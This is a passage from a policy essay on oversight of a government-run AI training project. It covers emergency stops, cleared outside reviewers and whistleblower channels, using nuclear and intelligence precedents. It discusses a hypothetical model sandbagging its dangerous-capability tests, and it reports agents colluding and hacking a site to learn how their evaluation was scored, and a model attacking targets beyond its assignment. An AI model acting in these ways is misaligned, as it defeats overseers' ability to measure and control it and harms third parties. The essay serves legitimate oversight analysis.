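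No statute can settle whether an order to stop a run would work technically. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are building emergency brakes, but that researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. This uncertainty favors halting a run early, while the model is weaker, although the evidence for halting will also be weaker then.

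The bill's definition of an incident includes a model concealing a capability from a monitoring mechanism, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". In the running case, the evaluator suspects her model of sandbagging in those tests, so even a company covered by the bill would have no incident to report.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's design, she could call the duty officer and stop the run that afternoon, even if her manager disagreed with her about the scores. She would have to justify the stop in writing within the hour. She could not prove sandbagging that quickly, but she could show the gap between the model's scores on harmless and dangerous problems and ask for a day to train a copy on similar tasks and see whether its scores jumped. On the invented figures, that day would cost $6 million. If the risk monitoring team refused, training would resume, and she would get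 another chance at the next checkpoint, where the project would have to explain to the board why low scores were evidence of safety when the model seemed to recognize the tests. If the project only let her request a pause, her success would depend on how quickly the reviewers answered and what happened if they didn't.

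## Cleared reviewers from outside the project

If the risk monitoring team restarts the training run, only people who work for the project will have judged the evaluator's evidence by then. A cleared external reviewer is an expert outside the project's chain of command who holds the clearances needed to inspect the project. They could examine the same test scores without having to meet a training schedule.

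How much cleared outside reviewers help depends on who picks them, who clears them, what they can see, what happens when they object and how much they can publish. Project leaders who dislike outside review can often make it ineffective by undermining one of these arrangements, without abolishing the review itself. The longest American experience with such review comes from nuclear weapons work. Congress created an outside safety board for the weapons sites in 1988, and the Energy Department has restricted the board's access twice in the past ten years.

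### What the nuclear weapons board can do

The Energy Department operates its nuclear weapons sites and regulates their safety. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) advises the Secretary of Energy on whether the public and workers are adequately protected. DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) reserves its five seats for respected experts in nuclear safety and excludes anyone with a significant financial relationship with the department or its contractors. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the President choose members. A similar financial rule would be harder to satisfy in AI, since many people who have trained frontier models own shares in the companies that would probably become the project's contractors.

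DNFSB's right of access looks strong on paper. The Secretary must provide "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, personnel and information that DNFSB considers necessary, and can withhold information only from people who lack the right clearance or don't need the information for their duties. DNFSB can also subpoena witnesses, require reports from the Secretary that include classified information, and station its own staff at the sites. In *Nuclear Safety* (2020), GAO, Congress's investigative arm, counted ten of these resident inspectors at five sites, where they watched daily operations and wrote weekly reports.

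These rights have two gaps that an AI project should not copy. The Secretary can refuse access to reviewers who lack clearances that he himself grants, so the head of the inspected department can decide who is fit to inspect it. Contractors have to cooperate only to the extent that their contracts require it or they consent. If a company ran the AI project, its contract would need to spell out the reviewers' access.

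When DNFSB finds a serious problem, it can send the Secretary a formal recommendation. The statute sets out what follows:

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a draft | DNFSB | At least 30 days before the final version |
| Accepting or rejecting the recommendation in writing | Secretary | 45 days from publication, or up to 90 if DNFSB agrees |
| Reaffirming or revising a rejected recommendation | DNFSB | No fixed limit |
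| Making a final decision and giving Congress the reasons | Secretary | 30 days |
| Planning how to carry out whatever he has accepted | Secretary | 90 days, or 135 if he explains the delay to Congress |
| Completing the plan | Secretary | One year, or longer if he explains the delay to Congress |

The Secretary can therefore reject a recommendation twice and carry on. DNFSB cannot order a halt, and the statute expressly prevents its design reviews from delaying the construction of a new facility. The board's influence comes mainly from the requirement that the Secretary publish his reasons. Even if he accepts a recommendation at once, about five and a half months can pass between the draft recommendation and a plan to implement it, and a training run might be over by then.

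For an imminent or severe threat, DNFSB follows a faster procedure: it sends its recommendation to the President and the Secretary at the same time, and the President decides whether to accept it. This would be a better model for an AI project, although the statute gives the President no deadline and lets the dangerous work continue until he decides.

Secrecy would weaken either procedure, because the duties to publish do not apply to classified information. Much of the safety information at a weapons site is unclassified, such as whether a building has a working fire protection system. But in a classified AI project, the recommendation and the reasons for rejecting it would probably both be secret, so the Secretary would lose little by saying no.

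DNFSB has nonetheless given workers a way to have their concerns investigated. At the Pantex Plant in Texas, where contractors assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, workers made allegations about quality checks on components that keep nuclear explosives safe. DNFSB investigated and reported 19 opportunities for improvement to the Energy Department in October 2025. DNFSB (2026) complained in an April letter to the Secretary that the department had missed the April 15 deadline to respond.

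### How the Energy Department restricted access

The department's first attempt to limit DNFSB was Order 140.1, issued in May 2018. GAO reports that the directors of the national laboratories had complained a year earlier that DNFSB was becoming the de facto regulator of all the department's operations, including those unrelated to nuclear weapons. The department also thought its old manual blurred the difference between an owner and an adviser. These were fair concerns, since outside reviewers have little reason to limit their own scope.

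The order went much further than clarifying roles. According to ExchangeMonitor, it excluded the department's employees and contractors from the scope of safety recommendations, put certain facilities off-limits, and required department staff to get direction from headquarters on what to say before speaking to DNFSB. DNFSB's technical director estimated that the order could cut the number of facilities it could enter by about 70 percent, Defense Daily reported. Dan Brouillette, the deputy secretary behind the order, said the department had never tried to deny DNFSB access to a facility or to the materials it needed, according to ExchangeMonitor.

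The rule about headquarters may have been the worst part for safety staff, because an engineer who needs permission to talk to an inspector has to tell management about her concern first, and management can help decide what she says.

GAO found that several provisions of the order were inconsistent with the statute. Congress amended the statute in December 2019 to confirm DNFSB's access and to include workers' safety in its mission, and the department issued a revised order in June 2020. But DNFSB officials told GAO they still worried that the department might read its remaining power to withhold information too broadly. Congress later directed the two agencies to write a memorandum of understanding, which they signed in 2022.

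The agreement lasted about four years. DNFSB (2026) told Congress in January that the Secretary had not formally denied any request in the second half of 2025, though some answers were late. On March 10, senior department officials asserted in a memorandum that the Secretary could refuse access to matters he considered outside DNFSB's jurisdiction. In its July report to Congress, DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit denials in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

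Several of the refusals came from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons program. It barred DNFSB from its regular safety call with the sites. It withheld the technical reviews behind two requests for permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex because the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes". For some other meetings and reports, it objected that the discussions were "pre-decisional", meaning officials had not yet decided.

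An AI project could apply the label "pre-decisional" to almost everything a reviewer would most want to see. Draft test reports and arguments about whether to continue training are pre-decisional by nature, and a reviewer who sees them only after the decision can't influence it.

NNSA also stopped supporting a DNFSB review of Pantex's electrical testers, which could cause a serious hazard if they sent stray current into a nuclear explosive. It wanted to consider whether DNFSB had jurisdiction. The question was reasonable because the statute excludes the safety of atomic weapons themselves, but the review stopped while NNSA, the agency under inspection, considered it.

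This account comes mostly from DNFSB, which has an obvious interest in the dispute, but its letters give dates and quote the refusals. In July it reported that the Secretary had not answered its April complaints. The dispute was still unresolved in November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on DNFSB's restricted access to the Nevada nuclear site.

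### A board with one member

DNFSB's membership has shrunk even more than its access. The board needs three members for a quorum. DNFSB OIG (2025), the inspector general's annual review of the board's management challenges, notes that the board had not been fully staffed since before the COVID-19 pandemic and fell to two members when its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired in January 2025. The acting chair, Thomas Summers, left when his term ended that October. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reports that this left Patricia Lee, whose term runs until October 2027, as the only member. She was still the only member in August 2026, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), an advocacy post that blames administrations of both parties for the vacancies.

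Congress allowed DNFSB to keep making recommendations and opening investigations for up to a year after losing its quorum, if the chair and one other member agree. The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose the power to make formal recommendations by January 2026. But when Summers left, Lee had no other member to agree with her, so on a strict reading the power lapsed in October 2025.

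GAO warned that DNFSB would then be able to offer only "nonbinding advice". Its formal recommendations never bound the Secretary either, but he had to answer them publicly. He does not have to answer informal advice. The vacancies may also have reduced DNFSB's access. In its April letter, DNFSB complained that some department officials had cited the missing quorum as a reason for not responding to it, although the statute contains no such exception.

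GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* reports that the 2020 defense act stopped members from serving past their terms in most cases. The same law restored DNFSB's access after the 2018 order. A member can stay on if leaving would deprive DNFSB of a quorum, but that exception apparently couldn't help Summers because DNFSB had already lost its quorum. The President must nominate a replacement within 180 days of a term's end or explain to the Senate Armed Services Committee why he hasn't. If he still nominates nobody, he can keep sending explanations every 90 days.

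A President could disable an AI review board in the same way, without firing anyone or criticizing the board. The simplest protection would be to let members serve until the Senate confirms their successors, even though this would sometimes keep a poor reviewer in place.

### JASON depends on its clients

JASON has more control over its membership, because its members choose new members. It is a group of mostly academic scientists, founded in 1960, who spend part of each summer on technical studies for the government, many of them classified. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted JASON to admit several people the agency had picked. JASON refused and lost its contract, although another Pentagon office soon took over as sponsor.

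In March 2019 the Pentagon told MITRE, the nonprofit that managed JASON's contract, to end the work, saying that its needs had changed and it now wanted only one study. NNSA kept JASON going with a temporary contract, but JASON had no legal right to continue. The Pentagon may have had ordinary budgetary reasons, but an official tired of unwelcome findings could have given the same explanation.

JASON answers only the questions its clients choose to ask, and it cannot inspect a laboratory uninvited. A government-run AI project might reasonably ask such a group whether low scores can ever be good evidence of safety when a model can tell that it is being tested. But if the project's leaders had decided not to worry about that question, they would not commission the study.

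### Who has examined AI models so far

Two government institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, do most of the official outside testing of frontier models, and both rely on companies for access. The US center is part of the Commerce Department. It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

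The companies have sometimes allowed useful access. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the British institute had tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment. Testers who saw only the public version, which refuses advanced cyber requests, could easily have missed this. The institute also published the result, whereas officials may be unable to publish the classified measurements that President Trump ordered in June 2026.

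These institutes are outsiders when they test a company's model, but the American one would be much less of an outsider in a government project, because its director would answer to the Commerce Secretary, who answers to the same President as the project. The British institute would be more independent, because no American official could dismiss its staff, but the United States could stop sharing models with it. The two countries have exchanged nuclear weapons information under a treaty since 1958, so allied review of a secret project is at least conceivable.

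Private reviewers have also investigated a serious accident, the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research published reports on it on August 26. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to work out how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

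METR needed extensive records of what the agents did and wrote to reach these findings, so OpenAI evidently showed outsiders some embarrassing material within about six weeks of the attack. But METR had no legal power to demand records that OpenAI preferred to withhold. Reading records of an accident is also different from testing whether the repairs work, which METR and Redwood's earlier pilot review did not do. A government reviewer should be able to return and repeat the attack to test the repairs.

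### What the companies have promised

The companies have since promised closer access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company and could see a problem develop, much as DNFSB's resident inspectors do. The evaluator could also hear about it in conversation with an engineer who would never file a formal complaint.

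Unlike a resident inspector, she would have no statutory right to be there. Either company could drop the pledge, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause training. If a government took over a laboratory, the pledge would not automatically bind it, and its security officers would have good reason to ask uncleared evaluators to leave on the first day.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It also concerns private companies, so it would do nothing for a government laboratory unless the government agreed to similar terms for itself.

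Financial auditing shows what can go wrong when a company pays its own examiner. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services. It approved accounts that hid Enron's debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and created a separate body to inspect the auditors, but no such law supports the accord.

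The September promises deserve fairly little weight compared with the tests and investigations already done, until evaluators have relied on those promises to report something a company disliked.

### The security cost of another reader

Each outside expert who learns a secret is another person who could leak it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in 1944 as a member of the British mission. American officials relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy, and he gave the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

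Few extra people would gain access, though. If 500 people already worked on the project, five reviewers would increase the number with access by 1 percent. The risk would probably rise by more than that, because reviewers would need to see several compartments and most staff would see only one. Reviewing on site would reduce the risk, since reviewers could use the project's computers, test a model without being able to copy it, and leave their notes in the building. They would seldom need the weights themselves.

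A shortage of cleared experts is harder to solve. The United States ordinarily grants security clearances only to its own citizens, and many leading AI researchers are foreign. Yoshua Bengio is Canadian and Geoffrey Hinton is British-Canadian, for example, and both endorsed the right-to-warn letter. Their governments could vet them for information the United States agreed to share, but American security officers might understandably want to do their own checks, because Klaus Fuchs, who spied on the Manhattan Project for the Soviet Union, had been vetted by Britain. Investigating a new applicant for a top-level clearance can take many months even when the investigation finds no problems.

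The project should clear a standing panel of perhaps a dozen people before training begins and approve them in advance for every compartment. Otherwise it could agree to any request for review and then stall the review while the reviewers' clearances were processed. A dozen people could not cover every specialty, so they should also be able to put narrow questions to uncleared experts using invented data. An expert on sandbagging, for example, could answer such a question without knowing which model prompted it.

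Withdrawing a clearance is an effective way to remove a critic. J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee of outside scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission in 1949 against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953 and voted 4 to 1 in June 1954 not to restore it. Its formal reasons were his character and associations, but the charges against him also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. An agency that doesn't run the AI project should decide on the review panel's clearances, and it should have to explain any withdrawal to someone outside the project.

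Secrecy also limits what reviewers can publish, but they could put the details in a classified annex and publish a short summary stating how many recommendations they made, how many the project rejected and whether it gave them everything they asked for. The summary would not tell an enemy how to build the model. DNFSB's July report to Congress concerned some of the most sensitive sites in the country, and it still listed each refusal by date and subject.

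The reviewers should write the summary themselves, since a project could truthfully announce that outside experts had examined its model without mentioning that they had seen only half the results. They should also be required to publish it on fixed dates. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026) shows how easily less formal publication can stop.

### Who should appoint and dismiss reviewers

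Reviewers who depend on the project may gradually stop challenging it, a problem known as capture. This can happen without corruption, because people who spend years in the same building as the project's staff tend to adopt their assumptions, and a reviewer may hope for a renewed contract or a later job. Limited terms and a ban on working for the project's contractors for a few years afterward would help, but each restriction would shrink a very small pool of candidates.

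Political capture can happen much faster. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear*, based on ProPublica's reporting, describes the pressure on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the President also nominates. In June 2025, Christopher Hanson became the first commissioner in its history to be dismissed. According to records of a meeting that summer, Energy Department lawyer Seth Cohen told officials, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." More than 400 people have left the commission since Trump took office, with heavy losses among reactor safety staff. Evidently, even a reviewer with a permanent job and a statutory mandate can be vulnerable to political pressure.

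Congress could bar the President from dismissing reviewers except for misconduct, but the courts might not uphold the restriction. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down that kind of protection for the single director of a powerful agency. The Court left more room to protect members of expert bodies that do not exercise substantial executive power. Reviewers who only inspect and report may therefore be easier to protect than the project's governing board, whose votes would be binding.

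GAO is a promising choice to appoint the reviewers. It works for Congress, and its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. The President chooses the Comptroller General with help from a list from congressional leaders, but only Congress can remove him or her. If GAO hired the panel, neither the project nor the President could dismiss a reviewer for an unwelcome report. However, GAO's reviewers could not order a halt, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. GAO would also need a statute that explicitly covered the project's classified work, because intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits.

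Even well-chosen reviewers can be denied access, as DNFSB's dispute with the Energy Department shows. DNFSB can report a refusal to Congress, but the work continues in the meantime. An AI project could instead treat a refusal as a gap in its safety case, so that the governing board would not approve the next stage of training until the reviewers had seen the results they asked for.

The project would object that reviewers could then delay it indefinitely by asking for more evidence. To prevent this, reviewers could have a fixed period, perhaps a week, to make their requests, and the governing board could reject an unreasonable one if it recorded why. A careless or hostile reviewer might still waste a few days, but that seems acceptable in exchange for removing the project's main reason to withhold evidence.

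In the running case, suppose the project had cleared the university researcher who studies sandbagging before training began. The evaluator could show her the full test records that week, and the researcher could run her own tests on the project's computers. If she concluded that the scores were noise, the evaluator would at least have an answer from someone with no stake in the schedule. If the manager refused to release the records, calling them pre-decisional, a panel with only DNFSB's powers would report the refusal to Congress, perhaps months later. Under the stricter rule, his refusal would keep the model from passing its next checkpoint. Without advance clearance, the researcher would probably still be waiting for her background check when the model finished training.

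## Taking a classified concern to an inspector general or Congress

If the project has no cleared reviewers, or her manager keeps the records from them, the evaluator has to take her concern outside the project herself. She can lawfully take classified test results to an inspector general, though she can't simply send them to a senator. An inspector general works inside an agency, investigates complaints, and reports to both the agency head and Congress.

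The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 set out how intelligence employees can take a complaint to Congress. According to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), a history for the Congressional Research Service, the Act gave them no specific protection against punishment, despite its name; that protection first came in a 2012 presidential directive. Congress had left intelligence employees out of the general whistleblower law, and it conceded in 1998 that the lack of a procedure "may have impaired the flow of information" to its intelligence committees.

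### How a complaint reaches the committees

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community works in the office of the Director of National Intelligence and takes complaints from employees and contractors' employees at all 18 US intelligence agencies and offices. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* also lets NSA employees go to the Defense Department's inspector general, and FBI employees to the Justice Department's. The deadlines are much the same for each inspector general. The table follows the rules for the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community in the U.S. Code's *Title 50, War and National Defense*.

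| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Filing a written complaint, or dictating one | Current or former employee, or a contractor's employee | No limit |
| Deciding whether the complaint appears credible | Inspector general | 14 days after the employee confirms that she intends to tell Congress |
| Forwarding the complaint to the committees, with any comments | Director of National Intelligence | 7 days |
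| Explaining how to contact the committees securely, if the inspector general did not find the complaint credible or pass it on accurately | Director, through the inspector general | No limit |
| Telling the employee about each action | Inspector general | 3 days after the action |

Until December 2024, the 14 days ran from the day the inspector general received the complaint. ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*, on its website, still gives the old rule. An evaluator who relies on it could lose weeks waiting, because the 14 days now don't start until she confirms that she intends to tell Congress.

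An employee who wants to go to the committees directly must first send the Director her complaint and notice that she plans to contact them, and then follow his security directions. She cannot ask a court to review anything the Director or the inspector general does. But she can tell a committee member or staffer that she has filed a complaint and when she filed it, so the committee can at least ask what happened to it.

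The inspector general has direct access to records and cannot be refused them solely because they are in a compartment. Since 2024, an employee who follows the security procedures does not break secrecy law by giving him classified information she was not cleared to see. But the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* allows the Director to stop an investigation to protect "vital national security interests". The Director then has seven days to give the committees his reasons.

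### Whether a warning about a model is an "urgent concern"

Only an "urgent concern" qualifies for this procedure. The term covers a false statement to Congress, a willful withholding of an important fact from Congress, and reprisal for an earlier complaint. It also covers a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency", and most warnings about a model would have to fit this broader category. The problem must relate to the "funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence activity" of the federal government, and it must be a matter of national security and "not a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters".

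In one respect this standard is easier for safety staff to meet than the one in S. 1792, the AI whistleblower bill, because a serious deficiency need not break a law or pose a "substantial and specific danger". An evaluator who could show that her project kept training after its dangerous-capability tests had become unreliable could fairly claim to have found a serious deficiency. She could easily show that a model that writes cyberattacks is a matter of national security.

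The requirement that the problem involve an intelligence activity is harder to meet. An NSA project to train a model for breaking into foreign networks would qualify, and the NSA's classified testing of private companies' models under the June 2026 executive order probably would too. A model that an Energy Department laboratory trained to design new materials probably would not, even if the project were secret and the model turned out to be good at hacking. Congress widened the definition in December 2022, and according to DeVine, the problem no longer has to involve classified information or fall under the Director's authority. But the definition still requires an "intelligence activity."

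Because policy differences are excluded, the wording of a complaint matters. "We should not build models this powerful" is an opinion about policy, while "The scores drop when the model can tell it is being tested, and nobody has investigated" is a technical claim that further tests could check. Her manager might still call the decision to continue a policy judgment about acceptable risk, and DeVine notes that whistleblower protections do not cover management disagreements either. She would do best to report the evidence and the lack of an investigation, and leave out her views on whether the country should build the model.

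The inspector general must also find the complaint credible, and has 14 days to decide. By law, the President is supposed to choose an inspector general with proven ability in accounting, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration or investigations. None of these skills would help much in telling whether a model is sandbagging or its test results are just noisy. The inspector general can hire consultants, but the law caps their pay at a little over $600 a day, which is low for a frontier AI researcher. Another option is to pay an outside organization for an analysis, ideally one whose experts already hold clearances.

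The inspector general can investigate a complaint about a substantial and specific danger to public health and safety even if it is not an urgent concern. The inspector general must tell the Director immediately about any "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, and the Director then has seven days to send that report to the committees. But for these complaints, the inspector general decides how quickly to investigate.

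### Agencies outside the intelligence community

Many versions of a government-run AI project would fall partly or wholly outside the intelligence community. The Energy Department's intelligence office, for example, is part of the intelligence community, but most of the department's laboratory staff do other work.

Civil servants outside the intelligence agencies can take classified information to their own inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel. The general whistleblower law also protects them if they take it straight to Congress, provided that the head of a non-intelligence agency classified the information and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. Going straight to Congress is much faster than following the 1998 Act, because they do not have to wait for an inspector general's verdict or a Director's instructions. They must still deliver the material securely to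 someone authorized to see it. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do.

This direct route has two gaps that would matter in AI. It covers civil servants but not the contractor employees who do most of the work at the national laboratories. It also does not cover information that an intelligence agency has classified. If the NSA had classified the results of a model's cyberattack tests, an Energy Department evaluator could not safely use this route to disclose them.

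The Office of Special Counsel does not look like a dependable alternative. POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* cites a law firm's finding that the office referred only 27 of 2,535 disclosures for investigation in fiscal year 2025. Many of the rest may not have warranted investigation, and the office was dealing with a surge of disclosures. But it also cut its referral target from 60 in fiscal year 2024 to 20 in fiscal year 2026. Weak complaints are a hard way to explain that cut, because the office set the 2026 target before those complaints were filed.

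### The complaint that led to an impeachment

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, his likely election opponent. Michael Atkinson, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, found the complaint credible and urgent. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, on August 26.

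Maguire did not forward it within seven days. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised him on September 3 that he did not have to, because the President's conduct was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority. Atkinson told the committees on September 9 that a complaint existed but did not reveal its contents. The administration gave Congress the complaint later that month, under heavy political pressure, and the House impeached Trump in December.

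The legal advice had some basis in the statute's text. A President's phone call about a political rival is not obviously part of the operation of an intelligence activity, and the definition at the time still referred to the Director's authority. But the Director could withhold the complaint while lawyers in the same administration decided whether it was an urgent concern. Congress addressed this problem in 2022 by giving inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to make that decision.

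That change should stop a Director from overruling an inspector general in the same way. It doesn't help an employee whose inspector general disagrees with her, or one who gets stuck at a later step.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

On May 21, 2025, an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. It alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report for political purposes. It also accused her general counsel of failing to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, according to the Associated Press' *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026). Gabbard denied wrongdoing.

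Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but she could not tell whether they were credible. On June 9, after receiving new evidence, she wrote that the allegation about the report did not appear credible and that she still could not assess the one about the general counsel. Her office closed the case that month.

The employee then chose to go directly to the committees, as the law allows, which required security directions from Gabbard's office. Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, reports that the inspector general's office asked for them at least once a month from June. Gabbard's general counsel told Christopher Fox, who became inspector general in October, that the complaint's complicated classification had contributed to the delay. In December, Gabbard told Fox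 that she had been unaware of the problem and would provide the directions as soon as practicable.

CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* reports that she gave final approval on January 30, 2026. Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on February 2, the day the *Wall Street Journal* revealed its existence. The statute's two main deadlines add up to three weeks, but the complaint took more than eight months to reach Congress.

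Republicans and Democrats disagreed about the complaint. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, read it, agreed that it was not credible and called the media coverage an attempt to smear Gabbard. Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, also read it and said he still had concerns about its contents and the delay. A spokesperson for Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the timeline showed that Gabbard did not understand her basic obligations.

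A complaint's weakness cannot justify an eight-month wait for instructions, because the direct route to Congress exists for employees whose inspector general was not persuaded. This complaint may well have been weak, and nobody has shown that Gabbard's office delayed it deliberately. CBS News mentions a government shutdown and turnover among her staff, which could explain some of the delay. If the Associated Press described the second allegation correctly, the complaint also accused the legal office that Fox had to ask about the delay.

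Later in February, that office warned the employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, not to brief members of Congress himself. It said that he or his client could break the law by revealing classified information, even by accident. The warning was reasonable for a top-secret complaint, but also fairly frightening to receive from the office of the official the complaint was about.

Johnson could not assess one of the allegations, which may be the most worrying detail for AI safety staff. An inspector general without technical advisers could easily be unable to assess a claim of sandbagging. Johnson had also thought the complaint would be an urgent concern if true, while Fox said he probably would not have considered it one. Because one person has "sole authority", the outcome depends heavily on who holds the job.

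### Dismissing an inspector general

The President appoints the intelligence community's inspector general, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss him. On April 3, 2020, two months after the Senate acquitted President Trump in his first impeachment trial, Trump told Congress that he was removing the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, because he no longer had the fullest confidence in him. The law required 30 days' notice, but Trump put Atkinson on leave immediately.

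In December 2022, Congress tightened the rules for removing an inspector general. The President must now give the intelligence committees detailed, case-specific reasons 30 days before a removal takes effect. During those 30 days, he can put the inspector general on leave only if he decides that the inspector general's presence in the workplace poses a specific kind of threat. In principle, this leaves enough time to finish handling a complaint, which needs 14 days with the inspector general and seven with the Director.

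The rules did not stop Trump from dismissing about 17 inspectors general by email on January 24, 2025, without the required notice or reasons. They included the Defense Department's inspector general, who receives complaints from NSA staff, and the Energy Department's, who would oversee a project at a national laboratory. Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were illegal, but she declined to reinstate anyone because Trump could have given notice and lawfully dismissed them again 30 days later.

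Her legal reasoning is hard to fault, but it means a President who ignores the notice rule may lose in court and still remove the inspector general immediately. If a training run will end in three weeks, losing the 30 days' notice could determine whether anyone examines the evidence in time. An acting replacement would take over the case and might be hoping for the permanent job.

### The Director's two jobs

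As Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton forwards intelligence complaints to Congress. Since October 2026 he has also led the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. In the announcement quoted in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), Trump told the group to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

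A complaint that a national AI project is ignoring dangerous test results would be unwelcome to anyone with that task. Clayton could not lawfully refuse to forward a complaint that the inspector general had found credible and urgent, but he could attach comments dismissing it, delay giving security directions, or stop the investigation on national-security grounds. The inspector general also works under his general supervision.

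The law anticipates conflicts of interest but handles them badly in this case. For instance, the head of the NSA can return a complaint that would create a conflict for them, and the Defense Department's inspector general then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense. Clayton is therefore the replacement when someone else has a conflict, but the Title 50 procedure has no equivalent rule for his own conflicts. The Secretary of Defense is not an especially neutral alternative, because his undersecretary, Emil Michael, also helps lead the task force.

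The conflict comes from one person holding both jobs, and it would remain if someone else replaced Clayton in both. None of this shows that he would suppress a warning. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has long paid people to report fraud, so he knows the value of informants.

### Whether Congress could judge the evidence

The committees that would receive the complaint are made up mostly of lawyers, former officials and career politicians, and their staffs are small for the number of agencies they oversee. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. GAO has since built a science and technology team, which could lend the committees specialists if those specialists had the right clearances.

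The committees' recent work suggests more interest in using AI and keeping ahead of China than in hearing from worried evaluators. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced its 2027 intelligence bill as having a "particularly strong focus on the global AI race", although its chairman, Rick Crawford, also said that the committee had a heightened duty of oversight because the agencies work in secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes 11 AI provisions. One would require agencies to report novel uses of AI to the committees before deploying them, and another would open an NSA test bed to outside researchers. None would require an agency to tell Congress that a model had produced alarming test results.

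Extreme secrecy would make expertise even harder to use. Fox wrote that only the "Gang of Eight" would ordinarily learn of a report as sensitive as the one in the Gabbard complaint, and only in a spoken briefing. The group consists of the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on both intelligence committees. They and a few staff eventually read the complaint itself but had to hand it back. A senator in that position could not show a graph of test scores to anyone able to interpret it.

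Congressional committees can get technical help from outside experts. In the late 1990s the Senate Intelligence Committee assembled a technical advisory group of them, which warned it that the NSA was falling behind changes in communications. A similar group for AI could draw on the project's standing panel of cleared reviewers. The committees also need to find out only whether someone independent has checked a model for sandbagging, which a lawyer can ask. They don't need to decide for themselves whether the model is sandbagging.

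Congressional committees can summon officials, demand records and try to cut off funding, but they cannot order a halt. The threat of an awkward hearing might persuade a project director to run another test, but passing a law to stop a training run would take far longer than most runs last.

### Repairs, and the President's objection

The easiest fix is Section 306 of the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill, which would require inspectors general to give a whistleblower security guidance within seven days of learning that she plans to contact the committees. This would close the gap that delayed the Gabbard complaint. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's summary, the inspectors general would provide the guidance themselves. The House version would give the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community law enforcement powers, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT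 featured in House intel bill* (2026). Those powers might help him investigate theft, but they would be of little use for evaluating a model.

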